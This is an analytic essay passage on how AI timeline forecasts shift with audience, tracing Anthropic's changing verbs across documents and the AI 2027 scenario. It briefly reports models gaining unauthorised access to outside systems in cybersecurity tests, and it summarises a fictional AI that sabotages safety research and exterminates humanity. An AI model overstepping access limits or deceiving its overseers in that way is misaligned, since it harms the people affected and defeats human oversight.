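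In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), the best-known study of public AI predictions, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. People with no grant to win also favoured that range, which weakens the explanation that researchers choose it because it is close enough to excite funders and too far away for them to check. Armstrong and Sotala didn't compare predictions by purpose, so their result doesn't settle whether predictions made to raise money gave earlier dates than others.

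### What people believe before they have an audience

Groups can differ sharply in their beliefs before anyone writes a pitch or a policy paper. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own staff and to the US public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of staff and 39 percent of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with 5 percent of US workers. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults.

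The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. But their experience of the technology differed. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26 percent said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 percent of staff. When Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into an economic model, the median projected growth rate for the US economy in 2030 was 5.4 percent for the public and 17.1 percent for staff. Beliefs about time savings contributed the most to that difference.

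Employees have little to gain from exaggerating in a questionnaire, though many AI employees own shares in their companies and may like to believe that their work will matter. The survey therefore makes it plausible that an AI company's early public dates reflect what its people think, but it doesn't confirm any particular date. The survey question was about a single Nobel-level discovery, whereas "powerful AI" would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and 2030 is several years later than the date Anthropic gave the government.

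The public also expects slower progress when the survey isn't run by an AI company. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

### What is left for purpose to explain

Much of the difference between the dates comes from differing definitions. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for "advanced AI", defined as a system that could succeed at a two-hour Turing test, a set of exam and coding questions and an Atari game. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave only a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or have a comparably profound effect. Hadshar found the same pattern among the people who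 answered both. Someone comparing forecasts made for two uses could mistake a difference this large for bias if the forecasts define the event differently.

Inside information is harder to separate from self-selection. Anthropic's staff have used the company's models more intensively than most people, and perhaps have used models that outsiders haven't seen, which is a reason to trust their forecasts more. But they also chose to work there, often because they already thought powerful AI was near, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 1,334 independent opinions would be. A company could distinguish the two effects by asking new employees for their dates before they start and again a year later. Selection would explain dates that were early from the start, while experience or social pressure would more likely explain a change during the year.

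Selection can also distort research. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its 2025 forecasting survey gave a median date of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. They took part because AI forecasting interested them. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that when Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts, specialists in general AI were the most willing to respond. Grace tried to avoid this by keeping the invitation vague and paying participants. Only 15 percent of those invited took part, but the imbalance she measured may have made the dates too late, because researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence sooner and were only 84 percent as likely as average to respond.

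Individuals disagree widely even when they use the same definition and much the same public evidence. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong in November 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each gave a median estimate for when AI could do 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo said 4 years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40. Their dates ran from 2027 to 2063, although they were writing for the same readers in the same week. Kokotajlo then worked at OpenAI, so he may have known more, but Sarma and colleagues report that even people in the same organisation who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half.

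These personal differences are larger than the effect that AI Impacts estimated for speaking in public. The choice of forecaster can therefore change a date more than the forecaster's reason for publishing it. Comparing what one forecaster tells different audiences would be a better way to measure the effect of purpose, because the forecaster's beliefs and inside information stay roughly the same.

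## Confidence and caveats in five statements of one company's forecast

Anthropic has told five audiences how soon very capable AI may arrive: readers of an essay by its chief executive, the White House, visitors to its website, a committee of Congress and the buyers of its shares. The first four statements all concern the arrival of powerful AI and appeared within nine months of each other. The company's evidence and beliefs probably changed less in that time than they would differ between two rival forecasters, so any differences in wording are more likely to come from the documents themselves. The predicted dates barely changed, but the verbs used to state them expressed very different levels of confidence.

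### Four statements about powerful AI

In October 2024 Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the good that powerful AI might do in fields such as medicine. He wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and added in the same sentence that there were ways it could take much longer. The year 2026 is therefore the early end of a range with no stated late end. He then assumed that powerful AI would come reasonably soon so that he could describe the five to ten years that followed, and the essay is mostly a projection from that assumption.

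On March 6, 2025, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its advice on a national AI plan. It wrote that, on current research trends, powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The introduction is much firmer, stating that "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", whose term ends in January 2029. The two statements are compatible, since a forecaster could sincerely write both while giving powerful AI a 15 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 30 percent by the end of March 2027 and 90 percent by January 2029.

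When Anthropic announced the submission on its website, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It attributed this to Amodei's essay, which doesn't contain it. The announcement changed the essay's "could" to "will", replaced the earliest date with an expected one, and left out the possibility of a much longer wait. It also narrowed the submission's "2027" to "early 2027". The narrower date is easy to misattribute to the submission because the page announces it.

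Read literally, the announcement is a very confident forecast. If "late 2026 or early 2027" means October to March, then in March 2025 Anthropic put more than half of its probability on a six-month window that opened about 19 months later. A lognormal forecast would need a spread (sigma) of about 0.2 to do that. With a sigma of 0.9, as in the forecast the official and the lender shared, the window could hold at most 12 percent of the probability, whatever the median.

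Three months later, the wording became weaker again. On June 25, 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, told the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that he believed powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" (Clark, 2025, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*). Something can be buildable even if nobody has built it. If early 2027 passes without powerful AI, Clark can still argue that the knowledge existed and that only chips or electricity were missing. His forecast would therefore be much harder to prove wrong than the web announcement, which gave the same date.

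| Statement | Speaker | Verb | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, October 2024 | Amodei | "could come as early as" | 2026 |
| Submission, March 2025, introduction | Company | "will be built" | By January 2029 |
| Submission, March 2025, definition of powerful AI | Company | "could emerge as soon as" | Late 2026 or 2027 |
| Web announcement of the submission | Company | "we expect" they "will emerge" | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
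| Testimony, June 2025 | Clark | "could be buildable by" | Late 2026 or early 2027 |

### Why the wording changed

New evidence, though the best reason for a firmer forecast, doesn't fully explain the one in the announcement. The announcement cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code, which Anthropic had just released, as further signs that powerful AI would arrive soon. But the submission cites the same model and still uses "could". New evidence also can't explain why Anthropic attributed the firmer forecast to an essay that Amodei wrote before that evidence existed.

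The statements may differ in confidence partly because different people wrote them. Amodei and Clark wrote in the first person, and both hedged. The company wrote the submission and the announcement as "we" but hedged in only one, so corporate authorship alone doesn't explain the firm wording. Different employees may have drafted the two documents, and they may have disagreed about dates. If so, "we expect" is weaker evidence of a settled company view than it seems.

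Careless paraphrase is the explanation that best fits the documents. In the submission, the sentence with "could emerge as soon as" is followed directly by a reference to Amodei's essay as a more thorough exploration of these developments. Someone who combined the two sentences could easily have credited Amodei with the forecast and lost the hedge. The change from "2027" to "early 2027" seems less likely to be a mistake, because Clark also used the narrower date. It may have been the company's working date all along.

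Intended use alone can't explain the differences, because the submission, the announcement and the testimony all supported the same requests: stricter controls on chip exports, government testing of AI models and faster federal adoption of AI. Their verbs still differed as much as a reader might expect between documents with different uses. Clark's testimony was more cautious than the announcement about powerful AI, but less cautious than the submission about electricity. In the March submission, Anthropic suggested that the government consider a target of 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. In June, Clark wrote that the company "estimates" the government "will need to build" that much.

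The forecast's purpose may still have affected which mistakes went uncorrected. A company that wants officials to act soon has little reason to notice that a summary makes its forecast sound more urgent. It would probably have noticed a summary that put powerful AI in the 2040s. If so, honest mistakes would accumulate in the company's favour without anyone deciding to exaggerate.

Amodei's 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued for binding regulation, including mandatory outside testing of the most capable models and a government power to block their release. He explained that scaling laws predict that AI's general abilities grow as developers use more computing power. If those laws hold "for only a year or two longer", he wrote, "we are likely to get" powerful AI. "Likely" is stronger than the "could" he used in 2024, but this time he stated a condition.

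He had better evidence by then, such as an Anthropic model whose skill at hacking had alarmed governments and banks. He also had a bill to promote. We can't separate these influences by comparing the two essays, because both the evidence and the bill were new in the second. His date didn't necessarily slip, even though he still put powerful AI a year or two away in 2026. In 2024 he gave the earliest date he thought possible, and in 2026 he gave a date by which he thought it likely. The second date should be later even if his beliefs never changed.

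### What the prospectus forecasts

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the regulator on October 26 and amended it on November 2 and November 10. Its most revealing statements about timing concern AI that speeds up AI research. That is a different event from the arrival of powerful AI, so the prospectus can't be read as a fifth version of that arrival date.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the three versions. The newsletter lists a bot as co-author, but it links to each filing, so readers can check the quotations. In October Anthropic warned that "we may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards. On November 2 it added that it had failed to identify one in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risk as its models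 improve. On November 10 it wrote that "we have met this threshold".

Under the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold when AI's contribution to research doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at baseline. Gains from more staff or chips don't count. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, because research also depends on things such as computing power. The threshold is well short of full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without people.

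"Have met" is partly a forecast, because the policy lets Anthropic declare the threshold met if it observes the doubling or *expects* it. In the November 10 filing, the company said it had relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) dated one day earlier stated that Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both documents can be right, but a reader who saw only "have met this threshold" would think Anthropic had already observed the doubling.

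There is good reason to allow expectations, because tests on finished models show how fast research was going some months ago, and a company that waits for them will make its safety decisions late. But outsiders can't check those expectations. Zinner notes that Anthropic's filing doesn't name the future models or give a size or date for the speed-up the company expects. METR, which reviewed the company's evidence, listed forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said it made the redactions because confidential details could help other developers move faster.

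In the same dispute, Anthropic reported in August that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which had read the unredacted report, calculated from the company's own figures that the factor was 1.97. The public statement was true but so vague that it would have been equally true of 1.2, and METR thought it understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

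It is hard to tell why the November wording is firmer, because a statement that AI may soon speed up AI research is both a warning and a sales pitch. Lawyers want a company to disclose a danger before it sells shares, but this danger is also the product's main attraction. TechSpot's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026) reports that the prospectus presents "closing the loop", or using Claude to build its successors, as one of the company's biggest structural advantages. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. Disclosure is the likelier motive for admitting that Anthropic had missed an earlier acceleration, because the admission makes the company look less in control and does little to sell shares.

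### Do more caveats mean more information?

The risk section of Anthropic's October filing runs to about 94 pages, by Nolan's count. It is more than four times as long as Meta's, but Meta's dates from 2012, when the company went public as Facebook. It is only 38 percent longer than the next longest in Mills's comparison, the 50,400-word section from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers.

Scott Alexander's test for evidence also works for caveats. A caveat is informative only if the company would have been less likely to print it if it were untrue. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Anthropic has ever missed an acceleration in its own research. Careful lawyers would include the October warning, that the company "may not identify" an acceleration, almost regardless of whether it had missed one. If they would include it 95 percent of the time when it had and 90 percent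 of the time when it hadn't, the reader's estimate should rise only from 20 to 21 percent. In the November version, the company admits that it has missed one. If a company would print that admission 60 percent of the time when it was true and 1 percent of the time when it was false, the estimate should rise from 20 to 94 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a brief admission can be more informative than pages of warnings about what may happen.

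Other specific admissions deserve the same attention. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company also acknowledged that it had underestimated how much computing power it would need. General warnings that models could misbehave or that demand could disappoint don't include past incidents or the direction of past planning errors.

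Readers of the prospectus disagree about whether it is frank. Mills calls it an unusually candid warning, and Nolan describes its risk disclosures as perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz thinks it downplays the danger "quite a lot", mentions existential risk only briefly, and consists mostly of repetitive boilerplate. The journalists judge the filing against other companies' filings, while Mowshowitz judges it against what Anthropic and its staff have argued for years. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. The press most often quoted the warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but investors can't tell from that phrase whether the company means a 20 percent chance or one in a million.

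A prospectus also describes dangers mainly as costs to the company. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that flaws in one model could carry over into the next and compound, and that its ability to release useful models "could be adversely affected" as a result. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, found that the risk section mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions deskilling, the loss of skills among people who rely on AI. He was arguing for a second kind of disclosure, based partly on his own register of AI harms, so he had a reason to look for gaps. But the gaps follow from the document's purpose. It covers what might reduce the value of the shares, so an official who uses it as a general survey of AI risk will miss harms to other people.

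Anthropic's computing contracts are better evidence of what it expects than its warnings are. According to figures quoted in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026), the company had made $637 billion of computing commitments, while many of its customers had made no multiyear commitment. A company that doubted demand for AI would be huge would be reckless to sign such contracts. But the total overstates how much Anthropic has risked, because either side can cancel one of the largest deals, worth up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX, with 90 days' notice. The contracts also show only that Anthropic expects huge demand for AI, which could arise without powerful AI.

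The warnings didn't stop investors from buying. Ingram (2026), in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, reports that the shares sold at $83, above the earlier range of $70 to $78. Buyers may have judged the risks acceptable or may have skipped those pages, and we can't tell which from the price.

### How the law affects what investors see

American law gives companies a strong reason to put warnings in a prospectus and leave projections out. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a *safe harbour* for forward-looking statements. Investors generally can't win damages over a failed projection if the company identified it as a projection and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. But the Act excludes initial public offerings from this protection.

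A prospectus is also subject to stricter liability. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can recover losses from a company if its registration statement was materially false or misleading, even if nobody meant to deceive them. The safe harbour doesn't protect a private pitch either, since it covers only companies that already report to the regulator. But an investor who sues over one under the main federal anti-fraud rule has to prove that the company lied or was reckless, so an honest mistake is much less dangerous to the company in a pitch than in a prospectus. A founder can therefore show a fund five years of projected revenue and omit those figures from the prospectus a year later.

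This can leave small investors with less information than large ones. While preparing to sell shares in 2012, Facebook guided the banks' analysts towards lower revenue forecasts, and the banks passed these on to some large clients. Other buyers had only the prospectus. Investors sued, arguing among other things that Facebook had said the growth of mobile use *might* hurt revenue when it already had. Facebook settled in 2018 for $35 million. The case gives lawyers a reason to replace "may" with "has" as soon as a risk becomes real, as Anthropic did on November 2.

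The choice of verb can also matter in court. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The company can still be liable if it omits facts about the basis for the opinion that would change how a reasonable investor understood it. "We expect" is therefore safer than "will" if the company is open about its reasons. Anthropic's explanation that it relied on expectations instead of observations fits this rule closely. Anthropic had no comparable reason to choose its verb carefully on its website in March 2025.

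The law also discourages visionary language when a company first announces an offering. Anthropic's notice of June 1, 2026, published under a rule that limits what such notices may contain, contains nothing about the future of AI. By June 5, however, the press was covering another Anthropic publication, on AI that builds its own successors. No evidence shows that Anthropic coordinated the two publications, but although only the notice was an offering document, an investor who followed the news would have read about both in the same week.

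An estimate of market size can contain a forecast with no date. *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026) repeats a *Wall Street Journal* report from August that Anthropic was likely to tell investors its market was worth more than $30 trillion. This figure is an *addressable market*, the revenue a company would earn if it won every customer it could serve. *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the figure roughly equals the whole output of the US economy, and reports analysts' view that it is as much marketing as mathematics.

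For comparison, the analyst Ben Bajarin, quoted by Fried as an optimist about Anthropic, noted that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software. To get from that figure to $30 trillion, an investor has to believe that AI will do a large part of the work that companies now pay people for. That belief is close to a forecast of AGI, but it has no date or probability that anyone could later check. If AI is doing only a tenth of that work in 2035, the company can reply that it could still win the market.

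OpenAI's investor disclosures don't yet allow the same comparison. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that OpenAI had also filed by June, but that its offering was now expected in 2027. Its clearest dated public statement remains its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI conceded that it might miss this target, which is more open than writing "we expect" without a probability. But a target also commits the company to less than a forecast would, because missing a target doesn't show that the company believed anything false.

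### How headlines make forecasts firmer

Journalists have much less space than companies, and conditions are among the first things they cut. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. This doesn't imply that it will come soon, since 2038 would qualify if most institutions are preparing for 2045. *Scientific American* ran its report under a firmer headline, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In the line below the headline, the magazine restored part of the condition, explaining that Anthropic wanted laboratories to prepare for a slowdown *if* models began to build their successors.

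A Chinese headline changed the first amendment to the prospectus in a similar way. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) translates as "Anthropic warns: AI's recursive self-improvement is close at hand". Anthropic had written that it might imminently meet a threshold for faster progress, which is a lower bar than recursive self-improvement. The article itself is more careful, reporting that no current model had crossed the threshold, that Anthropic planned to keep people in control of developing its most advanced models, and that sceptics might see the whole passage as promotion.

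Commentators can go further than headlines. Reuters, which saw a draft of the prospectus in September, reported that Anthropic was betting that AI would transform the economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity and the internet. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, quoted this and argued that it was an understatement. He thought the offering made sense only if Anthropic *alone* would have that effect by winning a race to a "godlike" superintelligence. He presented this as his own reading, but someone who repeats it without the link could easily attribute it to the company.

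All three examples became firmer as they spread, but they are too few to show how often this happens. Clark's testimony shows that later versions can also be weaker. Nobody has followed a random sample of AI forecasts through the press and counted the changes in each direction. Until someone does, checking each quotation is safer than assuming they all exaggerate.

### Tracing a forecast back to its first wording

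Checking usually takes less than an hour. Suppose a briefing paper states that "Anthropic predicts powerful AI by early 2027".

1. Write down the event, the verb, the date and any condition before looking anything up. Here the verb is "predicts", and there is no condition.
2. Find the document behind the claim. If the paper gives no source, search for a distinctive phrase. "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears in the submission, in Clark's testimony and in Amodei's 2026 essay, so it leads to all three.
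3. Read the definition and the sentences on either side of the forecast. In the submission, this turns up "as soon as", and the introduction turns up a second, much later date.
4. If the document credits someone else, open that source too. The web announcement credits *Machines of Loving Grace*, where the forecast turns out to be "could", with a warning that it might take much longer. Stop when the forecaster is giving a view of their own and no longer citing anyone.
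5. Put the versions in date order and mark each change in the event, verb, date and speaker. For each change, look for a stated reason. A change with a reason may be an update. A change without one, in a text that claims to be quoting, is probably an error.
6. Look for the same forecaster's latest statement, because the first wording shows only what they thought at the time.

A corrected briefing paper could read: "In October 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. In 2026 he thought it likely if scaling laws held for another year or two." This version is longer and less striking, but it names a person, distinguishes what he thought possible from what he thought likely, and includes the condition about scaling laws.

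Anthropic's policy page carried no separate announcement of the November determination when Zinner looked, so someone who checked only that page would have missed it. Companies can also edit their web pages without notice, so anyone who relies on one should save a dated copy. The securities regulator keeps every version of a prospectus, and comparing them takes minutes. The version matters even over short periods. An investor who read the prospectus on November 9 and bought shares when trading began ten days later would have relied on "may imminently meet" after the company had replaced it with "have met".

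## Choosing which scenario to publish

A forecaster who publishes a story about the future makes more choices than one who publishes only a date. She has to decide what year the main event happens, how many times the story branches, how each branch ends and how much detail to include. Suppose she sees a 70 percent chance that AGI goes well. She can write a good ending, a bad one or both, but readers can't work out the 70 percent from any of these.

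### What detail does to a story

Details make a story less probable and often more believable. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25 percent chance that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to replace a company's programmers. She then adds that the company keeps the system secret for a few months, that the government gets involved, and that a foreign state tries to steal it. Each detail is 80 percent likely if everything before it has happened. The chance of the whole story is

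$$0.25\times0.8\times0.8\times0.8=0.128,$$

or about 13 percent, roughly half the chance of the first claim alone. But three of the four claims now sound likely. A reader who goes by the average plausibility of the claims gets (25 + 80 + 80 + 80)/4, or 66 percent.

Professional forecasters make this kind of mistake too. In a study published in 1983, Kahneman and fellow psychologist Amos Tversky asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations were to both happen. The second group gave the higher probability, though the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone. The invasion supplies a reason for the break, which makes the break easier to imagine.

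A scenario's outcome can be much more likely than the scenario itself. If twenty mutually exclusive scenarios each have a 2 percent chance and all end in the same disaster, together they give it a 40 percent chance. A detailed scenario also gives critics specific claims to dispute and, later, to check against events.

A scenario can also be too ordinary. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland imagines a 3 percent chance each month of some extraordinary event. In any single month, most likely nothing extraordinary happens, but the chance of at least one such event in two years is $1-0.97^{24}$, or 52 percent. An author who always picks the most likely next step will therefore write too calm a future. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few surprises, though he notes that critics can easily attack each surprise.

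### The story and its two endings

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to describe as concretely as they could how superhuman AI might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on it full time, Romeo Dean helped part time, and Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants role-played how AI development might unfold, and got comments from more than 100 people.

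The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain. Until the end of 2026, its AI mainly gets better at programming and starts to speed up research. In early 2027, when AI has almost automated coding, China steals OpenBrain's best model, and the race between the countries tightens. AI then improves itself, going from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. Its goals drift from those of its makers, and staff notice signs that it is sabotaging safety research. Someone quits and leaks the warning signs to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to keep racing.

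In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and its AI designs successors that share the AI's goals instead of the company's. Robots build more robots in 2028. The United States and China sign a deal that seems to end their rivalry but leaves misaligned AI in charge. In 2030, the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain spends a few months moving to a safer design. The design works, although nobody had time to verify that it would.

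The team wrote the race ending first and thought it more likely. Lifland told AXRP that they added the hopeful ending partly to show what success would require, and partly because a single ending might have made them look more certain than they were. They had tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but couldn't make the international politics realistic. By their own account, then, the hopeful ending depends on luck, which readers may miss when the two endings appear side by side.

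Both endings follow the same events up to the vote. They offer two outcomes but only one timetable, with no branch for readers who think that AI will stall or that automating research will take twenty years.

### Why the story happens in 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, had median forecasts for AGI that were later than the scenario's date. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their April 2025 medians as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

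*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the story, forecasts the arrival of an earlier step, a "superhuman coder" that can do any coding task the best company engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. In the story, this coder arrives in early 2027. Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three forecasters from FutureSearch had a median of 2033, but according to their *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, the scenario's website at first published only an estimate of 2032 that left out factors outside the model. The supplement's summary table now includes the 2033 median.

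The early year has a fairly innocent explanation. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when work began in early 2024, and he moved it to 2028 only two months before publication. Lifland said that shifting the story by a year or two would have required a lot of rewriting, and the team still thought 2027 was the most likely single year.

A story made of likely events also tends to unfold too quickly, because it leaves out delays that are individually unlikely. *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a post on the authors' blog, gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30 percent chance. Each is unlikely, so the story would include none of them. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is $1-0.7^3$, or 66 percent.

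None of this required putting the year in the title. AI 2027 gave its authors' medians in a supplement and a footnote, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the front page explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median. AI Futures Project later acknowledged that the old medians had not been very prominent.

### A forecast that also persuades

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," and said the scenario was not a recommendation. Lifland told the podcast AXRP that the team also hoped to reach a wide audience, because people find a story more pressing than an abstract argument and are more likely to finish it.

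The case that *AI 2027* works as advocacy rests mostly on its form. The plot turns on a vote about slowing down, and in the likelier ending, the committee votes against it and humanity dies. Larsen had earlier founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, and the authors went on podcasts as different as the *New York Times*'s *Hard Fork* and Glenn Beck's show. In the same post about reactions, AI Futures Project wrote that it might start on policy recommendations, whose outlines wouldn't surprise anyone who had heard the interviews.

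On the other side, AI 2027 gave numbers that anyone could check and offered prizes for rival scenarios. Its authors also took bets, including one at even odds with Diego Basch on whether a superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028, though the $100 stake gave them little reason to be careful. Their later behaviour is better evidence that they were not purely campaigning. In the nine months after publication, both Kokotajlo and Lifland publicly moved their dates later, which embarrassed them in the press and weakened the case for urgency.

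The forecast therefore looks sincere, and its form was chosen with an audience in mind. Forecasting sincerely and reaching an audience can coexist as aims, but they conflict over how prominently to print a caveat.

### The dispute over the timeline model

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous writer and computational physicist, published a long critique of the model behind the superhuman-coder dates. One version of the model extends a trend in AI's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Lifland and Jurkovic started from a horizon of 15 minutes that doubled in 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance, and Jurkovic 40 percent, that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

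$$4.5\,(1+0.9+0.9^2+\cdots)=\frac{4.5}{1-0.9}=45\text{ months}.$$

On this curve, AI can do tasks of any length by about the end of 2028. The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula, so an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in early 2025 would reach that point on the same day. The model also included the assumption that AI would speed up research, which makes the date even earlier.

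The AI Futures team replied that they had meant the curve only for systems like today's, and that nobody should apply it to absurd starting points. That is a fair defence, since most models break down outside their range. But it doesn't answer titotal's other objection, that the data can't distinguish this curve from others. He fitted a different accelerating curve to the same eleven or so data points about equally well, and it gave a horizon of a few months in 2030 instead of an infinite one. The early dates in this version depended heavily on the assumed 10 percent.

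The second version of the model, which the team preferred, starts with the date when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but titotal found in the code that the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement. Lifland defended adjusting a fitted curve by intuition, though he agreed that the write-up should have been clearer about it.

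A graph the team had shared widely did not come from the model either, and Lifland conceded that it was unrepresentative. The error changed how accurate the forecast looked when people later checked it. By early 2026, the time horizon had grown only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph, but 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the actual model that reached superhuman coding in March 2027.

The team paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Lifland still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, and his revised model gave them roughly a 25 to 40 percent chance of arriving by the end of that year. He argued that any AGI forecast needs unproven assumptions, and that publishing the least bad model lets others improve on it. In titotal's view, attaching a rough model to a gripping story gives the model more authority than it deserves, and people had made life decisions because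 of it. He advised making plans that would hold up under great uncertainty.

The revision moved the medians of Lifland's two versions from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. Lifland and Jurkovic later disclosed a separate bug in the code that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way and shifted the median by about nine months.

We can learn more about the forecast's purpose from Lifland's concessions about presentation than from the bugs. The team had circulated a graph of his model's output, with a median in late 2028, instead of his overall view, which was 2030. They hadn't had time to graph his overall view, and he acknowledged that this may have been a mistake. He also agreed that they could have warned readers more prominently that events would probably unfold more slowly than in the story, but thought stronger caveats might have made them less credible to readers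 used to more confident writing. He hesitated to add a disclaimer about the role of intuition because some people might then dismiss the forecast, and he wondered whether this was motivated reasoning. The disclaimer went up in December 2025.

Nothing in this exchange suggests that anyone reported a probability they didn't believe. But the wish to be taken seriously seems to have affected which graph people saw and how long a caveat took to appear.

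### How the dates moved

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

While the scenario was being written, Lifland's median date for AGI moved seven years earlier. He attributes part of that shift, from 2038 to 2035, at least partly to spending time around people who expected AGI soon. In 2021 he had already applied a rule of thumb that people in AI safety lean towards early dates.

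AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had. Several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for an AI catastrophe, but they compared the year in the scenario with his new median. That comparison gives a delay of about three and a half years, whereas his median moved by about two and a half.

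In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November 10, Lifland and colleagues had returned to forecasting the year in the scenario's title, largely because of METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of this had been less than 4 percent. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

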